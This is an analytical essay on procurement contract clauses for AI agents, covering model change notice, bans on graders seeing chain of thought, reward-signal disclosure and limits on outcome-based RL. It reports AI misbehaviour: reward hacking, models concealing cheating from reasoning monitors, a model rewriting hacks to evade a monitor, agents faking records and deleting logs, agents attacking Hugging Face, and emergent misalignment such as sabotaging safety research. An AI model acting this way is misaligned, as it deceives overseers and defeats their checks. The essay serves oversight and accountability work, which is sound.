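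A developer that only trained the model may also escape the contractor's duty to vet subcontractors, because the final text defines a subcontractor as a firm that, among other things, "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data". MeriTalk, however, lists firms involved in designing and developing the LLM among those the duty covers. Mondaq adds that the final text still refers to the four June roles without defining them, and that GSA may or may not issue new clauses for them.

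### Should duties follow the data?

Nvidia lobbied for this result. Its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," FedScoop reports. Nvidia has an interest in the rule because it publishes models as well as selling chips, but its argument is good for most of what the GSA clause does. A company that never receives government data cannot leak it, and a developer that posts its weights online may not know that a contractor has used them. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, asked GSA to leave out open-weight model developers that host nothing.

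A rule that binds whichever companies handle government data would bind the wrong company in a training clause. The developer knows how the model was trained, and it chose the graders before the agency entered any prompts, when no government data was involved yet. Handling data is a fair guide to which company could lose the data, but it has little to do with which company trained the model to report work it did not do.

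*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, argues that contractors should have a narrower duty because they can answer only for what they control. If GSA had accepted both this argument and Nvidia's, nobody would be responsible for how a resold model was trained. GSA left the main contractor responsible, and Legal 500 warns that this holds even when the contractor does not control the underlying model.

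That responsibility covers little of the training. A reseller did not design or train the LLM, so its "reasonable efforts" might mean only choosing a reputable model and writing sensible instructions for it. If the model learned during RL to misreport its work, neither the reseller nor the developer would clearly have broken the sentence about training.

A buyer can put the duty on the vendor, which chose the model and is being paid. The vendor can get a promise from the developer, choose a different model, or charge for the risk. Putting duties directly on every developer would work poorly, because a developer that gives its weights away has no reason to accept them and might bar government use instead. But asking a developer to sign a commitment seems fair if it earns licence fees from the sale.

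### Notice when the model changes

The promises about successors depend on the agency learning that a successor is coming. GSA's drafts contained several change terms, and some of them survive in the final text:

| Event | March draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| A change weakens safeguards or truthfulness | Notice within 7 days of identifying it | Notice within 7 days |
| The contractor plans to replace a model | 30 days' notice of material changes to the disclosed AI systems | 30 days' written notice |
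| The developer retires a model | No separate deadline | Notice within 5 business days of the developer's own notice |
| The agency wants to try the successor first | Reasonable effort to give access alongside the old model, for 30 days (major version) or 15 (minor) | Best efforts to give access when an outside provider retires the old model |

The final text keeps the seven-day notice, as FedScoop's quotations confirm, but probably drops the evaluation periods. The law firm PilieroMazza (2026) found the 30-day and 15-day periods still in the June draft, again on a reasonable-efforts basis. But Legal 500's list of the final deadlines includes no evaluation period, and its account of access to a successor mentions no minimum number of days. An agency that wants a trial period should write one into its own order. The March draft expressly allowed the parties to an order to revise the change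 terms, which could have helped or hurt an agency depending on how careful and well advised it was.

In the March draft, the seven-day notice period started only when the contractor identified the problem. If the developer changed the model on 1 March and the contractor detected the effect in testing on 1 April, notice was due by 8 April, after 38 days of use. A contractor that never tested would never have to give notice. The final deadline for retired models has a similar weakness, because it runs from the developer's notice. If a developer gives 30 days' warning and the contractor takes its full five business days, the agency has about 23 days to prepare.

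The seven-day notice also depends on the effects of a change. The contractor must report a change that increases bias, weakens guardrails or makes the model less truthful. That notice is not due if the developer starts scoring the chain of thought and the model's test results stay the same, though a buyer worried about scheming would most want to hear about this kind of change. A training clause therefore needs to require notice of changes to the training itself, whatever their effect on test results.

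### A clause for identity and change

The new clause extends Schedule 1 and adds a Schedule 3:

> 1. Schedule 1 lists every model that may answer the buyer's requests, by name, version and hash of its weights. Each is a Covered Model.
> 2. Schedule 3 gives the Training History of each Covered Model, meaning every process that set or changed its weights. This includes pretraining, all RL phases, training on other models' output, and changes after delivery. For each process, Schedule 3 states the dates, the company responsible, any model whose output the developer used, and which training records survive. The vendor warrants that Schedule 3 is complete.
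> 3. The vendor will give the buyer 60 days' notice before it supplies a new model or changes the weights of a Covered Model. With the notice, it will update the schedules and either repeat each training warranty for the new or changed model, regardless of when the training took place, or state which warranties it cannot repeat. The buyer may refuse the model if the vendor cannot repeat every warranty.
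> 4. During the 60 days, the vendor will let the buyer use the old and new versions side by side. If the buyer refuses the new version, the vendor will keep the old one available for a further 120 days.
> 5. If a security emergency requires an immediate change, the vendor may make it before giving notice. It will tell the buyer within two working days and complete the steps in paragraph 3 within 30 days.
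> 6. The vendor will notify the buyer within seven days after it or the developer learns that any other change has weakened the model's safeguards or made its answers less truthful.
> 7. If another company trained a Covered Model, the vendor will obtain that company's signed promise, enforceable by the buyer, to supply the facts in the schedules and keep the records they list.

The 60 days match the time the earlier clause gives the assessor to sample graders, so the agency can have the result before it switches. GSA's 30 days would have run out halfway through the sampling. Paragraph 6 covers changes that don't alter the weights, such as a new system prompt. The time limit runs from when either company learns of the problem, so a vendor that never tests cannot use its ignorance as an excuse if the developer knew.

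A vendor will probably object most to paragraph 3, because some developers adjust their models often and 60 days is a long wait for a small fix. The usual compromise is a pinned version, a copy of the model that the developer promises to leave unchanged for a set period. The agency's agent would stay on the pinned copy and get small improvements a few months later than other customers.

Paragraph 7 will not work if the vendor has built its agent on an open-weight model, since the developer has little reason to sign anything. In that case the agency can strike the paragraph and have the vendor write "unknown" in Schedule 3 beside each fact that the developer has not published. If most of the RL entries are "unknown", the agency can decide before it signs whether it still wants that model.

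## Clauses on what the reward may measure

Once the schedules are settled, the agency has to choose what to ask about the training they list. The easiest promise to check is that no grader received the chain of thought during RL, because that is a yes-or-no fact about each grader.

### Why developers keep graders away from the reasoning

Suppose a task is so hard that an agent almost never finishes it honestly. In one episode, the agent writes in its reasoning that it will skip the tests and report a pass, then does so. In another, it does the same thing without mentioning it in its reasoning. A grader that reads only the final message gives both episodes full marks. A grader that also reads the reasoning gives the first episode zero and the second full marks, so training makes the silent version more likely. The model still reports passes for tests it never ran, and people monitoring its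 reasoning lose the easiest sign of it.

If a developer used this grader, it could no longer tell whether the agent had stopped cheating or had only stopped mentioning it. A developer might still be tempted to use the grader because, on tasks the agent can do honestly, it would also push the agent towards honest work.

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT is short for chain of thought) gives this as the reason for the company's policy against grading reasoning directly, and says its earlier research showed that the effect can happen. OpenAI has since recommended the rule to others. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. One of its guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How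 OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calls these guidelines initial and expects to change them, and no customer can enforce them. Still, an agency buying an OpenAI model can fairly say that it is asking OpenAI to promise something the company already recommends.

Feedback from a monitor can help a model get past it. In an experiment described in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic took training transcripts containing reward hacks that its monitor reliably caught, and prompted the model to rewrite them to be harder to detect. With one attempt, the model never got a hack below the level at which the monitor would report a severe issue. When it had up to ten rounds of five variants each and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got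 about 40% of them below that level. Anthropic considers the repeated version unrealistically adversarial because the company does not train against the monitor. A developer that did would give its model similar feedback, although rewriting a transcript on request is different from learning through reward.

Other evidence suggests that a small amount of grading does little harm. OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning in several experiments. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* finds these experiments compelling for the properties they tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but adds that rare admissions of misaligned aims might disappear after much less training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* finds no meaningful loss of monitorability from ordinary RL at current frontier scales.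 Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as deception.

A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide even when it played no part in grading. Anthropic says that reading it is not a reliable way to detect harmful intent in general, because models often leave out important information. It makes the weaker claim that Mythos Preview probably cannot do long, step-by-step thinking about a topic without some of it showing in the text. That would help to expose an elaborate covert plan, but it would help less with a model that says "tests passed" without running them, since that takes little planning.

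The agency may never read the raw reasoning, since Anthropic mentions that users see automatic summaries. The ban would then help the agency mainly through the developer's own monitoring and testing, so it is of little use unless somebody does that monitoring.

### Two developers that broke their own rule

Anthropic disclosed in the same report that reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. It attributed this to a technical error that affected three groups of environments: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the code included preference models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives no percentage for them. Anthropic does not know how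 much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it plausible that there was some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

OpenAI discovered its own breach when it built an automated system to detect graded reasoning and ran it over past training. The breach affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

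OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of its findings, and added information after Redwood's reviewer complained that crucial facts were missing. The reviewer reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes, and that OpenAI gave two arguments for its conclusion. The first is that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the second is that a monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no difference in the monitorability score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

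The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI, and says its evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. To explain the remaining concern, the reviewer imagines that the model mentions power-seeking aims in 0.1% of the affected episodes and that the grader marks down only those. The model could then learn to stop mentioning such aims while every measurement OpenAI published stayed the same. For the agency's model, 1.5% of the 10 million episodes would be 150,000 affected episodes, and 150 of those would mention such aims. Whether 150 low scores could teach a model to stop mentioning them is unknown. The reviewer could not settle the question for GPT-5.4 Thinking either, partly because OpenAI treats the scale of its RL as commercially sensitive.

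The review also finds OpenAI's case very reasonable if the reader gives the company the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" if the reader assumes that it chose its evidence to persuade. A buyer who asks for a warranty need not suspect bad faith, but has decided not to rely entirely on goodwill.

Both companies had decided not to train against the reasoning, and both did so by accident in several models. A vendor could therefore sign a flat warranty in good faith and already be in breach. It may ask for "reasonable efforts" instead, but that standard is a poor fit for a fact the developer can check. Redwood Research guesses in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that noticing the error in Opus and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours' work, and that a process to catch most faulty environments would have taken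 a couple of weeks. At the hypothetical $150 an hour used earlier, two weeks of one person's time would cost about $12,000.

### Grader, see and reasoning

A one-line ban depends on the meanings of "grader", "see" and "reasoning", and the two incidents show where each could fail.

The Redwood review uses "grader" for a language model that reads transcripts and produces scores. A contract that used this meaning would not cover ordinary reward code, where Anthropic's error occurred. The contract's definition should also include code and people.

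"See" could mean that the grader received the reasoning or that the reasoning influenced its score. Influence causes the harm, but it is very hard to prove. OpenAI could show only that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two versions of the blind grader with slightly different prompts. If those two versions disagree 3% of the time, as the reviewer thinks plausible, the comparison could not detect a 1% effect. The clause should refer to receipt, because whether the grader received the reasoning is a yes-or-no fact.

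The vendor's one fair objection is that a script might receive the whole transcript as a file but read only the last line, so the reasoning reaches the grader but cannot affect the score. Some of Anthropic's 8% may have been harmless in this way. The clause can exempt a grader made entirely of code if its score cannot depend on the reasoning, but it should not exempt a model grader, because nobody can show that part of a model's input had no effect on its score.

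The natural definition of "reasoning" is the text a model writes in the separate channel developers set aside for it, including text between actions. This definition misses the thinking that models sometimes do in the answer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models don't sharply distinguish the two places, so training on the answer has in effect trained the reasoning too, much more than the accidental exposures did. A contract can't close this gap, since the grader has to read the answer.

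### Indirect exposure

A developer can keep the reasoning text away from a grader and still supply something made from it, such as a summary. A contract can ban only the cases where something supplied to the grader would change if the reasoning were replaced and the model's answers and actions stayed exactly the same.

| Route | Would the grader's input change? | Treatment in the clause |
|---|---|---|
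| Another model summarises the reasoning for the grader | Yes | Banned |
| A monitor reads the reasoning, and episodes it flags score zero | Yes, because the flag could change | Banned |
| The score falls as the reasoning gets longer | Yes, if the length changes | Allowed if the vendor lists it |
| The model repeats its reasoning in its answer | No | Allowed |
| A penalty on answers also changes how the model reasons | No | Allowed |
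| A filter reads an older model's reasoning, and the new model imitates the transcripts that pass | Outside RL, so the test does not apply | Disclosed in Schedule 3 |

The vendor will probably argue most about the monitor. OpenAI recommends live monitoring of training runs, with an automatic pause when something goes wrong, and a buyer should want that too. Pausing a run or repairing a faulty environment does not lower the model's score for what it wrote. If the developer gives zero to every flagged episode, the monitor becomes a grader. Discarding the flagged episodes has a similar effect, because the model then learns only from episodes in which it did not cheat or cheated without saying so.

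Penalties on the length of a model's reasoning are harder to judge. A developer has a good reason to discourage long reasoning, because it uses more computing time. But in OpenAI's monitorability research, models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, so a heavy penalty on length could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. If the developer has to list the penalty, the agency can ask how heavy it is.

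The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* tests whether penalising a model's answers also changes its reasoning. In one task, a model had to work out whether an object would set off a detector, and the researchers penalised it for using the word "detector" in its answer. They then checked whether the word also became rarer in the reasoning, where no penalty applied, an effect they call feedback spillover. According to the Redwood review, researchers have observed such effects, and it is very plausible that they matter more than the small share of reasoning that OpenAI graded by accident. The review therefore warns outside activists and company staff against focusing too heavily on graded reasoning. A buyer likewise should not use all its bargaining power on the ban on grading reasoning.

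Anthropic's report also shows why the agency should ask about imitation. Mythos Preview learned from older models' transcripts, and filters with access to the reasoning had screened some of them. Those older models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. No vendor could promise that such a chain is free of these influences, but it can disclose the filters it knows about.

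### The records that settle it

The grader's code, including the step that assembles its input, shows what the grader could have received. If the grader is a model, its prompt template shows where the developer inserts the transcript and whether the reasoning is removed first. Input logs show what the grader actually received, and they are the only direct evidence if the code did something its programmer did not intend. Researchers at Redwood think that reading 100 random inputs would probably have caught Anthropic's error, if the reader knew to look for reasoning.

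If the developer has deleted the logs, an assessor can repeat the replacement test with working copies of the graders. The assessor takes a finished episode, replaces the reasoning with unrelated text of the same length, and runs the step that assembles the grader's input. Matching the length keeps a permitted length penalty from confusing the result. Any difference between the original and new inputs shows that the reasoning affects what the grader receives. Redwood suggests comparing scores, but comparing inputs is better because a model's scores vary from one attempt to the next.

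The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also recommends write-once storage for agents' transcripts, so nobody can edit them later. A transcript alone does not show what the grader received, so the contract should require write-once storage for the grader's inputs too.

### Accidental exposure and the clause

The clause needs a rule for accidents. If it excused every accident the vendor reports, even an 8% exposure would not be a breach as long as the vendor reported it, while excusing none would punish a vendor for one stray test script. A numerical limit is a compromise, but no research has established what share of episodes is safe, so the parties have to choose the number on other grounds. A sensible limit is one that a developer with a decent checking process should be able to meet. At 0.1%, the limit for the agency's model is 10,000 episodes, or two environments' worth. Anthropic's 8%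 would be 800,000 episodes, or about 160 environments' worth.

The clause must also specify the total that the percentage is measured against. OpenAI's findings refer to a "portion of training" with graded reasoning, and the Redwood reviewer could not tell how much of the whole RL run that was. An exposure of 1.5% in one portion might be a much smaller share of the whole run.

> 1. The vendor warrants that no grader received reasoning in any RL phase of a Covered Model for which Schedule 3 lists surviving grader records.
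> 2. A grader is any code, model or person whose output affects the score of an episode.
> 3. Reasoning is the text that a model writes in its reasoning channel, before or between its actions. Text in its answers, actions or messages to users is not reasoning, even if it repeats reasoning.
> 4. A grader receives reasoning if replacing the reasoning while leaving the model's answers and actions unchanged would change anything supplied to the grader. This does not apply to a grader made entirely of code whose score cannot depend on the reasoning.
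> 5. The developer may use reasoning to monitor a run, stop it or repair an environment. It may not use reasoning to change an episode's score or to choose which episodes the model learns from.
> 6. Paragraph 1 does not apply to a score penalty for the length of reasoning that the vendor lists in Schedule 4.
> 7. Accidental exposure is not a breach if it affected no more than 0.1% of all RL episodes in the model's Training History and the vendor reported it within 14 days after the vendor or the developer found it. The report will give the share of episodes, the environments, the dates, how the developer found the exposure, and the results of any tests of its effect.
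> 8. Schedule 3 will name every filter that had access to reasoning when it selected training data.
> 9. For each successor model, the vendor will ensure that the developer keeps the grader code, grader prompts and grader inputs from every RL phase, in storage that does not allow editing, until one year after this contract ends.

For Model 1, the clause covers only phases whose records survive, because the vendor cannot check the others. Under paragraph 9, the vendor cannot use this reason to limit the clause for successor models. If the developer finds that graders received reasoning in 8% of a successor's episodes, the vendor cannot repeat the warranty for that model, and the agency may refuse the model under the earlier clause on model changes.

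A flat limit applies regardless of when the exposure happened. Redwood suspects that episodes near the end of training may matter disproportionately. The dates in the vendor's report at least let the agency ask about the timing.

In addition to the ban, the agency could require the vendor to supply monitorability scores for each new model. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. It publishes monitorability scores in its system cards, the documents that describe its released models, and has released test data and code that other developers can use, although some of its tests rely on private data. A sharp fall in a vendor's scores would be a reason to ask questions even if no grader ever received the reasoning. A steady score is weaker evidence, since the model in the Redwood review's example stopped mentioning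 its aims while its score stayed the same.

### Listing every reward signal

A wider clause would require the vendor to list every reward signal, meaning each measurement that feeds into an episode's score, and its weight. The list might show that in coding tasks the project's tests count for 90% of the score and a preference model's rating of the closing message counts for 10%. The agency would then know what the developer rewarded the model for doing, which it would not learn from a general description of the training.

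Developers have good reasons to refuse. They choose weights through expensive experiments, and a competitor that obtained the list could skip many of them. The list would also reveal the developer's training priorities, as a list of environments would. Developers withhold training details even in safety disclosures. Anthropic removed passages from the training section of its Mythos Preview report to protect intellectual property, and OpenAI withheld the scale of its RL. A public agency may also have to release documents it holds, depending on its freedom of information law.

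Even a complete and accurate list of reward signals and their weights could mislead. Suppose a model attempts one coding task 64 times and passes the tests every time, earning 0.9 from them on each attempt. A preference model with a 10% weight rates a confident closing message at 0.8 and one that admits a doubt at 0.4, which adds 0.08 or 0.04 and brings the totals to 0.98 and 0.94. Because RL works from the differences between attempts, the preference model alone determines what the model learns from this task, and it trains the model not to admit doubt. If the effect spills over, the model may also stop expressing doubt in its reasoning, even though no grader received any reasoning.

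A vendor could also comply in form by grouping graders under vague labels. The agency's model has 2,000 graders, and "task success, 90%" could describe nearly all of them without disclosing the few that reward a convincing explanation. "Safety stop" could name a rule that gives zero reward to any episode in which the model's reasoning mentions cheating. "Preference model" does not specify what the people who trained it preferred. The vendor could also leave out a filter that picks transcripts for imitation, because it is not a reward signal.

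The list is more useful if it shows what each signal receives and how much it matters in practice. The Redwood review proposes measuring the effect of access to reasoning as the average difference between the scores of a grader that sees the reasoning and one that does not, divided by the standard deviation of the reward (a measure of how much the reward varies). The parties can adapt this to any signal by measuring how much of the variation in reward between attempts at the same task comes from it. In the 64 attempts above, the preference model has a nominal weight of 10% but accounts for 100% of the variation.

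The agency does not need the full list to protect itself against false reports. It can ask only about signals that receive the model's messages to users or anything made from its reasoning. That leaves out the many graders that only run tests, and with them much of what a competitor would want. An assessor could read the detailed version and give the agency a shorter one. Outside access on that scale has some precedent. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements of November 2026 under which four outside assessors may receive source code and training data from OpenAI, depending on what each evaluation needs. The narrower clause could read:

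> For each Covered Model, the vendor will list every reward signal that received the model's answers or messages, or anything derived from its reasoning. For each signal, the list will state what it received, what raised and lowered its score, the share of RL episodes it scored, its weight in those episodes, and its share of the variation in scores between attempts at the same task. The vendor may group signals only if they received the same inputs and scored them by the same rule. The assessor may read the full list. The buyer will receive a version without the names or contents of environments.

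The clause requires the vendor to list its reward signals but does not forbid any of them. If the list shows that a preference model gave lower ratings to messages admitting doubt, the vendor has still complied, so the agency also needs a right to refuse the model or a separate ban on the practice.

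## Clauses on outcome-based reinforcement learning

A list of reward signals could show the agency what each grader measured. Some researchers worry more that many of those graders reward a result regardless of how the model got it.

Suppose an environment asks an agent to move benefit records into a new database, and the grader checks that every old record has a counterpart. In one episode the agent cannot convert 40 damaged records, so it invents replacements and deletes the error log. It gets full marks, so training makes it more likely to delete the log in future episodes. A longer task gives an agent more chances to do something early that increases its reward later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that long tasks let an agent tamper with the tools meant to oversee it.

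Some scoring rules also fail to penalize cheating. In July 2026 OpenAI agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026) relays an analysis of that test by Brad Knox of UT Austin and two co-authors. An agent that could not answer a question got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Cheating with even a 5% chance of going undetected therefore scores higher on average than an honest admission. Knox thinks the scoring was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. A training environment with the same rule would also reward cheating.

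Cheating on tasks is different from scheming. A model that learns over thousands of tasks that concealment is rewarded might also conceal things elsewhere, for aims of its own, but this is much less certain. RL can only reinforce things the model tries, and a developer that notices a loophole can close it. Farquhar and colleagues think that, for now, developers can probably detect and fix reward hacking before it does catastrophic harm.

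### Why a ban is unrealistic

Current agents depend on outcome-based RL. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes training against outcome-based checkers as the way developers extend RL to mathematics and coding. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports that a small open model with 14 billion weights, trained on outcomes alone, topped the leaderboard for AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. The same method also improved software repair. Barber and Denain found significant growth in environments for office work, such as filing reports and manipulating spreadsheets, which is close to what the agency is buying. A vendor that accepted a ban on outcome-based RL would probably have to supply an older or weaker model.

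### Does reward hacking spread?

The best-known evidence that learning to reward hack can lead to broader misbehavior is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Anthropic told a model about certain hacks, in its prompt or through synthetic documents, then ran RL on coding environments from Anthropic's production training where those hacks worked. The models that learned to hack also misbehaved in unrelated tests, which researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), a Redwood Research paper, the results included sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals.

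Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly, because they have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models and programming problems that had three deliberate loopholes. The models consistently learned to hack, but whether this led to wider misalignment varied. In the worst runs where the prompt described the hacks, the overall misalignment score was between 4.0% and 6.4%. It reached 12.8% in one run that used synthetic documents. A single test, in which the model could frame a colleague, accounted for most of the increase. GPT-OSS-120B barely changed when it learned to hack from prompts.

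Jose and Stastny got a clearer effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so it could pass only by hacking. By the end of RL, the runs that learned to hack did so almost every time. Misalignment scores had risen in those runs but not in the runs that never learned to hack.

Anthropic reported that preventing the hacks, broadening the safety training, and inoculation prompting all worked as countermeasures. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny confirmed that repairing the environments and inoculation prompting both kept misalignment low. They also note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models they tested.

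Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model before RL by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model endorsed this view when questioned, even under challenge. After RL, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to hack without the documents. A model's stated attitude to hacking is therefore very weak evidence that a vendor trained it well.

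These experiments used deliberate hints and broken tests, which makes them unlike careful commercial training, but hacking also appears in finished models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours), 71 hours if it discarded those attempts (13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

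METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

### What MONA changes

Ordinary RL credits each step of an episode with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan, but only in ways the overseer can recognize as useful.

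Suppose an agent writes tests in one step and code in the next. Easy and thorough tests both earn 1.0 for being correct, but the code then earns 1.0 against easy tests and 0.6 against thorough ones. Ordinary RL credits the easy tests with 2.0 and the thorough tests with 1.6, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA credits both with 1.0, so the agent gains nothing by making the tests easy.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment on Gemini 1.5 Flash. With ordinary RL, the model wrote correct but very easy tests, and its code did badly on separate, good tests. The model trained with MONA, using the same scores for each step, earned less reward but wrote better code. In another experiment, an agent had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary. By design, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted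 it 70% of the time. The ordinary RL agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, which the monitor missed. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.

MONA's drawback is that the agent won't learn strategies that work for reasons the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players before it proved brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing the expected answers directly into the code. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems and advise developers to improve monitoring and detection first, so an agency that required MONA would be going beyond their advice.

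### A cap on the share of outcome-based episodes

Instead of a ban, the agency could cap the share of RL episodes that are outcome-based. The answer then depends heavily on what "outcome-based" means. Suppose the vendor's 10 million episodes divide as follows:

| Kind of episode | Episodes | Only the final result is scored | The final result affects the score | Later steps affect the reward for earlier steps |
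|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many steps, scored on the result alone | 5 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many steps, scored on the result plus a tool-use bonus | 1.5 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Many steps, each scored, with no score for the result | 2 million | No | No | Yes |
| One reply, scored on the result | 1.5 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share that counts as outcome-based | | 65% | 80% | 85% |

The tool-use bonus is realistic, since *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes a search agent that earns a bonus for using its tools only if its final answer earns some reward. A 70% cap would allow this training run under the narrowest definition and forbid it under the other two. A developer over the cap under the narrowest definition could comply by adding a tiny bonus to some environments, with almost no effect on training.

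The definition in the last column best addresses the worry about concealment, because an agent can set up a later reward only if that reward counts towards the earlier step. Farquhar and colleagues' ordinary RL agents received scores for individual steps and still learned to hack. The definition must also cover simulated steps, because the hints about nationality came back when the researchers gave approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result. For the contract, an episode is therefore outcome-based if later steps, real or simulated and whoever took them, affected the reward that the training algorithm credited to an earlier step. An overseer's prediction of how useful a step will be does not make an episode outcome-based.

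A cap would still be a poor clause because no experiment described here shows that 60% is safer than 85%, and a cap on RL wouldn't restrict earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that hacking introduced before RL can become severe during RL, even in weak models, and carry over to unfamiliar domains.

### A cap on task length

A cap on length addresses the worry about long tasks more directly, but its drawback is easier to see. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) compared web agents trained with limits of 5 and 20 steps. The agent with the 5-step limit learned quickly, then got worse with more training. The 20-step agent learned slowly but did better in complex settings that required exploration.

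Developers already have a reason to start with short tasks. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and every step matters, it will complete a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts, too rarely for the agent to learn much from the result alone. In a simplified mathematical model, *h1* (2025) shows that gradually lengthening the tasks overcomes this problem as effectively as scoring every step does. A cap on task length would rule out the last stage of that process, when the agent practises tasks as long as those its users will give it.

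The step count is also easy to change. A step usually ends when the environment responds, so an agent can take three steps instead of 60 by putting 60 commands into three scripts rather than sending them separately. Capping the share of long episodes can also still leave most steps in long episodes. If 1 million episodes average 100 steps and the other 9 million average 5, long episodes are 10% of the total but contain 69% of the steps.

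### A duty to find and repair hacks

This design requires the developer to look for reward hacking, fix the environments where it finds any, and keep the rate of remaining hacks below a stated limit. The parties need to agree on what counts as a hack before they can measure that rate. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as models converging on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward". That explains the concept well, but a vendor could dispute what its engineers intended. METR's definition of cheating is easier to apply because it depends on whether the model exploited a bug in the environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed.

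The rate then depends on what the parties count. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 environments have a loophole, and the model uses it successfully in 4,000 of the 5,000 episodes in each, for a total of 80,000 successful hacks. Suppose the model also tries and fails to hack in another 320,000 episodes, and 4 million of the 10 million episodes earn a high score. The rate is 0.8% of all episodes, 2% of high-scoring episodes, or 4% of all episodes if failed attempts count. It is 1% if the parties count the share of environments in which the model used a loophole.

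The most useful measure is the share of high-scoring episodes that are successful hacks, since those are the episodes that teach the model to hack. A developer can lower a rate measured over all episodes by adding tasks that the model nearly always fails.

Hacking rates from public tests are no substitute for clauses about training, because they measure how the finished model behaves in the tester's scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash over 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, though it cheated far more often on the trap task described earlier. METR warns that prompts and the wording of tasks can change how often a model cheats. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* reports Gray Swan's statement that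 it pays for these evaluations itself, so a buyer can reasonably use them to choose a vendor.

### The four designs compared

The remaining design is disclosure alone, in which the vendor states the shares and rates without promising to keep them below any level.

| Question | Cap on outcome-based share | Cap on task length | Find and repair, with a rate | Disclosure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
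| What act? | Limiting how often later steps affect earlier rewards | Limiting the steps in an episode | Searching for hacks and repairing environments | Stating facts about the training |
| Which training? | All RL phases | All RL phases | RL phases with surviving episodes | Any phase the vendor can describe |
| What record? | Grader code and training settings | Episode logs | Sampled episodes and repair records | The statement and the records behind it |
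| Who looks? | Assessor | Assessor | Assessor | Buyer, with spot checks by an assessor |
| What counts as failure? | A share above the cap | A step count above the cap | Too many hacks in a sample, or a missing search or repair | A false or missing statement |
| What exceptions? | Research runs | Research runs, and perhaps a final stage on long tasks | Environments built to study hacking | None needed |

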